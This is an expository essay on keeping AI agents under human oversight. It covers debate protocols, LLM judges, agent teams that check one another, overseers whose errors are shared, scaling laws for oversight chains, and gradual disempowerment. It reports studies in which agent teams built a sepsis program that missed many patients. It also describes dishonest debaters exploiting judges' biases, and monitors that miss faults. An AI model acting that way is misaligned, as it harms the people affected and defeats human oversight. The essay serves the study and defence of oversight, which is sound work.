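Most questions don't come as circuits, so the debaters have to break them into parts themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One AI system writes the code and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The debate narrows to which version of a software library the company runs, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

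Debate fails if a debater breaks the question into parts that nobody can check. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows both her and her opponent, Bob, that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe. If only one is false and he has to guess, he will lose 999 times in 1,000. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes, who described it in 2020, encountered it in experiments with human debaters.

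Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice's reward in each round depends on how far off Bob's estimate was in the direction she named. In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob can say that each of Alice's claims is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, while maintaining that one of them must be false. Whichever claim she picks, she can expect to show an error of only about a tenth of a percentage point, so she gets almost no reward for her lie. Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, rather than Bob having to find the flaw in her claims.

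Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with computing power comparable to Alice's, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero if she is dishonest. For an honest Alice to win, she must know the correct answer to every smaller claim, and her argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The number ρ sets the limit on this effect. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

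Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each study means at most a 4 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be right is much less stable. Its ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure.

The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d levels of division. With five levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1/4,096. With a ρ of 100, it is one in a trillion, which is probably too little to train anything. (This is the result as corrected in July 2026. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, because it defined stability differently.)

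If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but an overseer that rejects too many true claims isn't much use. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about how serious the problem is. At the time, she read the definition of stability as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed with her assessment. Stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for a claim, and nobody has established how often there is for the questions people care about.

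One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters must be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. Another commenter asked about people with a consistent bias, such as towards believing cheerful claims. Irving called this a big issue. Debate can reduce a disagreement to a claim that a person can judge, but if the person judges such claims wrongly, the debaters will learn to exploit that.

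### What an AI judge has to see

Many companies already use one language model to judge another's work, without a debate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) treats such a judge as a regulator in Ashby's sense and measures how its usefulness depends on the information it receives. One test used instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. Two small language models wrote responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each response and listed its faults, and the model that wrote the response revised it once. A program then counted how many constraints the responses met before and after the revision.

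The judge saw none, a random 63 per cent, or all of an instruction's constraints. The table shows the change in the share of constraints met, for 300 responses.

| What the judge saw | Change after one revision (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No constraints | −12.0 |
| 63 per cent of the constraints | +4.2 |
| All the constraints | +4.8 |
| No judge: the model was only told to revise | +5.9 |

A judge that doesn't know the requirements does harm because the model acts on its false complaints. In a larger run with 1,080 responses, this judge's reports led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds of revision with this judge, the share of constraints met fell from 85 to 68 per cent.

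Kumar and colleagues list this result under requisite variety, but the judge could make the same complaints in every version of the test. The versions differed in how much information the judge had about which complaints were true. In the entropy form of Ashby's law, this is the mutual information between the regulator and the disturbance. A judge that can't see the requirements has very little of it, even if it can make thousands of different complaints.

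Longer reports from the judge didn't necessarily help more. When the judge gave only a score from 1 to 5, which carried at most 1.56 bits, the result improved by 3.6 points. When it listed the constraints it judged broken, the result improved by only 1.3 points, because it wrongly listed 60 per cent of the constraints that the response had met.

Fully informed judges did better in other results than in the last row of the table, which seems to suggest that they are useless. Over three rounds, the judge's reports raised the share of constraints met by 7.5 points, compared with 4.8 for revision alone. With a different judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose 7.1 points in one round when the judge saw all the constraints. On arithmetic problems, scores rose 5.7 points with this judge but fell 19.3 points when models were only told to revise, because they changed answers that had been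 right.

All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so newer judges probably make fewer false complaints. But a more capable judge can't recover information that nobody gave it. In a test on finding errors in text, the most capable judge did worse without the source material than a mid-range judge did with it. A judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of that material found 98 per cent as many errors as one given all of it. An overseer with a small share of the right information can therefore be useful and cheap to run, although someone has to work out which share it needs. Ashby's theory was little help in predicting these amounts, since most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from it failed.

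### Agents that check one another

A company could have its agents review each other's work instead of using a separate overseer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

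The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weakest it was 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

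Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The next table shows how much some of the other arrangements improved on an ordinary team, on average, in the sepsis task.

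| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The specification and the safety lead each helped, though how much depended on the model. Combining them was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks. The group chat also helped in the sepsis task, but its effect was too uneven to be statistically significant.

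Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves an issue for someone else to deal with. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the harm if they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. The safety lead was responsible for checking the whole program and had permission to change any part of it. In Ashby's terms, the team already had enough possible responses, but without a safety lead, nobody both received information about the whole system and had to act on it. The specification hardly changed how often the agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of it.

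The study treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. A hospital might want a different balance and would have to tell the agents so. All five models were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. A safety lead who can check the work of eight programmers might need help from other overseers to check the work of 950.

### Who regulates the regulators?

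Adding overseers can help because, in Ashby's account of amplification, a regulator can bring about another with much more capacity than its own. An overseer therefore does not need another of equal capacity above it. *The ECCO System* points out that once one part of Ashby's homeostat has made the other stable, the second part can deal with disturbances by itself. In mammals, genes shape the brain, and the only thing above the genes is natural selection, which favours species whose genes use their limited capacity well. That chain needs no regulator at the top, but natural selection selects only for survival. A chain of AI overseers needs people at the top if it is to serve what people want.

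Each level of AI oversight can greatly reduce the disturbance that reaches the next. Suppose agents produce 10 million bits of disturbance a day that need a response, the same amount as the enemy divisions in Ashby's example of the general. If one AI overseer handles 90 per cent of this and a second handles 90 per cent of the remainder, 100,000 bits reach the person, who can supply 288,000 bits of response a day. This works as long as each level handles its share correctly and passes on what it can't handle.

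Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy holds that weaker and less certain regulators need more levels above them. *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) developed it for human societies. Suppose a system faces 20 bits of disturbance and each level of regulators can remove five. The system then needs four levels. If uncertainty about the right response wastes one of each level's five bits, the system needs five levels. With stronger regulators that remove ten bits per level, it needs only two.

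Aulin wrote that more hierarchy can make up for a lack of regulatory ability only "to a certain extent", in a remark quoted by Joslyn. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* points out that each level can also add noise, corruption and delay to the signals that pass through it, and recommends using few levels and making each as capable as possible. For AI agents, improving the agents or their first overseer may therefore help more than adding a third overseer above them.

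Adding overseers also helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each overseer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and any one of them can stop an action it catches. If their mistakes are independent, two overseers together miss 1 per cent and three miss 0.1 per cent. Now suppose each still misses 10 per cent overall, but 5 per cent of harmful actions are of a kind that none of them can recognise, and they miss the rest independently. Two overseers together then miss about 5.3 per cent, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

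| Number of overseers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if half of each overseer's errors are shared | Missed if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 10% |

If each overseer misses 10% of harmful actions and there are 100 such actions an hour, three independent overseers together let one through every ten hours. Three that share half their errors let through five an hour, and adding more overseers of the same kind would barely reduce this. Copies of one model, or different models trained on similar data, are likely to share many errors. Kumar and colleagues scored their revisions with a program partly for this reason. If the judge that suggested changes and the judge that scored them had made the same mistakes, those mistakes would have looked like improvements.

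In a chain where every level has to work, shared errors have the opposite effect and make oversight more reliable. Suppose people trust a weak overseer, which vouches for a stronger one, which vouches for an even stronger one, and each step has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, all three succeed 73 per cent of the time, and a chain of five succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time, however long it is. A long chain of independent steps can therefore be less reliable than any of its links, whereas a group of independent overseers who can each stop an action is more reliable than any of its members.

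*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when a chain of AI systems is used, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. It measures strength in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and assumes that the strongest AI is 400 points above the overseers people trust at the start. In chess, a player with that advantage would score about 91 per cent of the available points on average. Oversight in stages succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent of the time in three other games, and these rates fall further for stronger systems. The games are simplified and the models in them date from early 2025, so the figures are a rough guide at best, but they don't support the idea that a chain of overseers is safe merely because each one is only a little weaker than the next.

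The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An overseer may therefore miss more faults with the next generation of agents than it did with the last, so people need to keep measuring its miss rate by planting known faults in the agents' work. They can also measure how many errors two overseers share by comparing which planted faults each one misses. Suppose each misses 100 of 1,000. If their errors are independent, they should have about 10 misses in common. If they have about 50 in common, roughly half their errors are shared, and the company would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a program or the bank's own records, than from a third overseer like the first two. The test covers only the kinds of fault that people think of planting.

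## Fine-grained and large-scale decisions

An overseer that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that appears only when many actions add up. One answer is for agents to make the small decisions and people to make the large ones. For example, a minister could set the school budget while AI tutors choose each child's next exercise. This works only if there are few enough large decisions for people to handle, and if the small ones don't add up to a large change that nobody chose.

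### Variety at the right scale

Ashby's law accounts for how many responses a regulator has, but not for how many of its parts must act together to produce each one. *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) generalised the law to include this. For example, two people who can't cooperate can't move a couch, even though each may be able to move hundreds of different objects.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give this idea an exact form. They divide a system into components and pair each component x with a variable y, which represents the situations that require different responses from x. The system matches its environment if, for every pair,

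H(y|x) = 0

This means that no component responds the same way to two situations that need different responses. Like the condition in Ashby's law, this one is necessary but not sufficient.

Their simplest example is two rooms, each with a thermostat that is either on or off. If the rooms need heat independently, the thermostats must be able to act independently, because a single switch would sometimes heat a warm room or leave a cold one unheated. If the rooms always need heat at the same time, the thermostats must switch on and off together. Government has the same two problems. One national education policy won't suit towns with different needs, but towns that each make their own rules can't effectively regulate a company that operates in all of them.

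Some services need both large-scale and fine-grained responses. In health care, nearly everyone can get the same vaccine, so a large central organisation can deliver it, but managing individual patients' care takes many different local decisions (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, 2019).

### Complexity profiles

A complexity profile gives the amount of information in a system's behaviour at each scale, where scale is roughly the number of components that act together. To calculate it, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam cut the system into two pieces, then cut one of those pieces in two, and continue until every component is separate. The complexity at scale 1, C(1), is the entropy of the whole system. For larger scales,

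C(n) = I(A;B)

where I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, the two pieces separated by the cut that brings the number of pieces to n.

Under the multi-scale law of requisite variety, a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. The proof relies on the matching condition that each component's state determines the state of its part of the environment. Any two groups of components must therefore share at least as much information as the corresponding parts of the environment do. The law holds for any sequence of cuts to the system, as long as the environment is cut the same way.

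Suppose each thermostat is on half the time.

| Thermostats | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at scale 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always in the same state | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the rooms always need heat together, their profile is the same as the table's second row. Independent thermostats then have two bits overall and the rooms have only one, so Ashby's original law doesn't rule out the thermostats. The multi-scale law does rule them out, because at scale 2 the rooms have one bit and the thermostats have none.

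The totals in the table are equal because of the sum rule, which states that the complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the components' individual entropies. A system must therefore give up some independent behaviour to gain coordinated behaviour. Workers on an assembly line can produce many copies of one product, while the same workers working separately can make small numbers of many different products. The rule assumes that the components and their individual behaviours stay the same, so a factory that adds machines or workers can increase both independent and coordinated behaviour.

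### A thousand one-bit choices

Suppose 1,000 agents each choose between two suppliers with equal probability. Each choice carries one bit of information, but the information in the full profile of choices depends on how the choices are related.

| Agents | Complexity | Total over all scales | Typical variation in the first supplier's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 bits at scale 1, none above | 1,000 bits | 16 |
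| Groups of ten, identical within each group | 100 bits at each scale from 1 to 10 | 1,000 bits | 50 |
| All identical | 1 bit at each scale from 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 500 |

The last column gives the standard deviation around an average of 500 orders. When the agents choose independently, their differences largely cancel out, so the supplier can expect about 500 orders each time. If the agents are identical, the supplier gets either 1,000 orders or none.

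Dictating all the choices would take 1,000 bits for independent agents, 100 for the groups and one for identical agents. At ten bits a second, sending them would take 100 seconds, ten seconds and a tenth of a second, respectively. Shared behaviour therefore takes few bits to steer but has large effects. This helps people only if they control the shared bit. A supplier that finds a phrase that sways one of the identical agents can use it to sway all of them.

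*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports this problem in experiments with real models. In one test, 16 agents each had a job to send to one of two simulated servers. The larger server could process six jobs a round and the smaller one two. When agents running an OpenAI model could see how many requests each server had just received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten agents it turned away all moved to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all returned to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. The jobs finished sooner when the agents couldn't see the request counts.

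In another test, the larger server had failed and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had jobs left and one round to finish them. When agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the server could recover and saw a record of a successful request, all nine chose the larger server in every trial. Six jobs succeeded, and the smaller server went unused. If two agents had used the smaller server, eight jobs would have succeeded. The agents were right that the larger server was working, but the group wasted capacity because they all responded to the evidence in the same way.

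Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without telling it what the number was for. In some groups every agent got the same number, and in others each got a different one. With two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with different numbers spread out more across the servers and completed more jobs. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, so someone reviewing the choices one by one would have had little chance of seeing why these groups did better.

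### What the top of a hierarchy can handle

Bar-Yam used the multi-scale law to argue against central planning and strict hierarchies. In his textbook *Dynamics of Complex Systems*, he argues that a hierarchy's collective behaviour can't be more complex than the individual who controls it. If all coordination must pass through the leader, it can't contain more information than the leader can handle. This is Ashby's rule that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel, applied to an organisation.

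Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam calculate profiles for a hierarchy of seven people: a leader, two deputies, and two workers under each deputy. Each person's behaviour consists of three variables, which we can take to be one bit each. In a strict hierarchy, everyone copies all three of the leader's bits. In a looser one, suppose everyone copies one bit from the leader, the workers copy another from their deputy, and people decide their remaining bits themselves.

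| Hierarchy | Scale 1 | Scales 2 and 3 | Scales 4 to 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 bits | 3 bits each | 3 bits each | 21 bits |
| Looser | 11 bits | 3 bits each | 1 bit each | 21 bits |

As Bar-Yam argues, the strict hierarchy can do no more than the leader could specify alone. The looser hierarchy has nearly four times as much variety overall, but only one bit of it involves all seven people. The leader's capacity therefore limits what everyone does together under the leader's direction, but the organisation as a whole can do much more.

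The example doesn't prove that coordination needs a leader. A complexity profile describes which behaviours occur together but not why, so seven equals who all responded to the same news could have the same profile as the strict hierarchy. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *Social Complexity* says that organisations can avoid the limits of strict hierarchies when their members coordinate directly with one another. Bar-Yam's argument applies only where coordination has to go through the top of the hierarchy.

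If an AI system coordinates the agents, a person's capacity no longer limits how complex their joint behaviour can be. Suppose a human leader can give 1,000 agents ten bits of shared instructions a second, while an AI coordinator can give them 10,000 bits. If the agents can act on all of these instructions, the coordinator can make up to a thousand times as many large-scale decisions as the person could. There are then too many large-scale decisions for people to make them all.

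People would have to treat the coordinator as another delegated regulator, setting its goals and limits and checking its results. Its mistakes could affect every agent at once. People could also limit it to a few shared instructions and let the agents respond to local conditions. That would keep the large decisions few enough for people to make, but the group would lose some of the benefits of closer coordination.

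### One agent for each person

Having no coordinator also has costs. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The agents in a team could send one another messages. The study used four simulated settings:

- Researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.
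- Programmers wanted corrections merged into shared software before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all of them.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups arranged meals or trips together, and one member had a special request.

Teams produced worse group outcomes in every setting. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them.

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
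|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, the shared agent met the special request about twice as often as teams did, averaged over the models tested.

The causes differed between the two tasks. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16. Nobody was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent's context before the agent committed in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

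Paliskara and colleagues also found ways for teams to beat the shared agent. In the software task, they told the agents which corrections had priority and added a lead agent that dropped the last one. With both changes, teams achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone. Putting four corrections in order takes only 4.6 bits, so a person could easily supply this large-scale decision. In the clinic, a few instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent.

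These results support leaving the details to agents while people decide the priorities. But the researchers found the right instructions only after studying what had gone wrong, and the remedies differed between settings. For example, letting only a lead agent place the group order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. The computing and software scores also depend on the value the researchers gave each user's work. In a real laboratory, deciding whose research matters most would itself be a large decision, and a shared agent might make it without anyone noticing.

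### Effects that no single decision reveals

Agents can cause a large change that nobody decided on, even without coordination. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each choose between a local shop and a national chain. At first, half choose the chain. After an update to their model, 60 per cent do, and the local shops lose a fifth of their trade.

Someone who reviewed a single purchase would learn almost nothing about this change. If the old and new versions are equally likely to be running, one purchase gives less than 0.01 bits about which one it is. A thousand purchases are enough to tell, because the chain's orders rise from about 500 to about 600, while chance typically moves them by only 16. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe the same effect in a gas, where one molecule's velocity gives little information about the temperature, but a large group of molecules is enough to determine it almost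 exactly.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that changes like this could lead people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. People exert some of that influence deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems depend on human workers, which helps keep the systems serving human interests. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence may weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power and each one pursues the goal it was given. People could then lose control through millions of smaller decisions, even if they still hold elections, set budgets and vote on boards.

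A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the most convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. It argues that people who own capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders of the main states and AI companies, who would be few enough to reach an agreement. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since the AI might make them better than people do.

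This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. It is less reassuring for most people because, as the post acknowledges, they would also lose their influence if a few others held all the power. One reply to the post is that even aligned agents may fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues likewise argue that individually aligned agents can produce unsafe outcomes when they share limited resources. *Worse Together* gives this worry some support, but many of the failures it reports came from inaction and unread messages, which better agents might avoid.

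In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People who feel they are losing influence may organise, protest or demand new laws. History gives good reason to expect some resistance, but whether it comes in time depends on people noticing the change while they can still reverse it.

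### What people would have to see and change

To keep control of the large-scale results, people need figures that describe many decisions at once. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the share of corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Companies and governments would also need to watch more local quantities and have some way to change each one.

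| What to measure | How people could change it |
|---|---|
| Money that agents spend without approval | Cap spending from the shared account |
| How often agents make the same choice | Use different models or give agents different instructions |
| Share of trade going to each supplier | Set a maximum share |
| Demand for a shared resource | Set quotas, prices or priorities |
| Share of important decisions made by AI | Reserve some decisions for people, and keep staff who can make them |

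Reading such figures takes little capacity. A percentage rounded to the nearest whole number carries at most 6.7 bits, so 50 of them carry about 330 bits, which take roughly half a minute to read at ten bits a second. Samples also don't need to be much larger as the system grows. A random sample of 1,000 purchases can distinguish a 50 per cent share from a 60 per cent share about equally well whether the agents make 100,000 purchases or 100 million. Deciding what to count may be harder. For example, if a manager approves an AI's recommendation after ten seconds, a company might record that as a human decision.

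Changing the figures may be harder still. Suppose a hospital finds that AI makes 90 per cent of its treatment decisions and wants to reduce that to 50 per cent. If it has dismissed most of its doctors, it may need years to hire and train replacements. An annual report could have given enough warning while the AI's share was rising by five percentage points a year, but only if the hospital had set a limit and kept enough doctors to enforce it. The hospital could check whether it has enough by occasionally having doctors run a ward without the AI.

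People can also miss a change because they are measuring the wrong things. A report on prices and delivery times wouldn't show that local shops were losing trade. This resembles the problem of unnamed attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Keeping a random sample of the original decisions is a partial safeguard, because people can later count something that nobody thought to measure.
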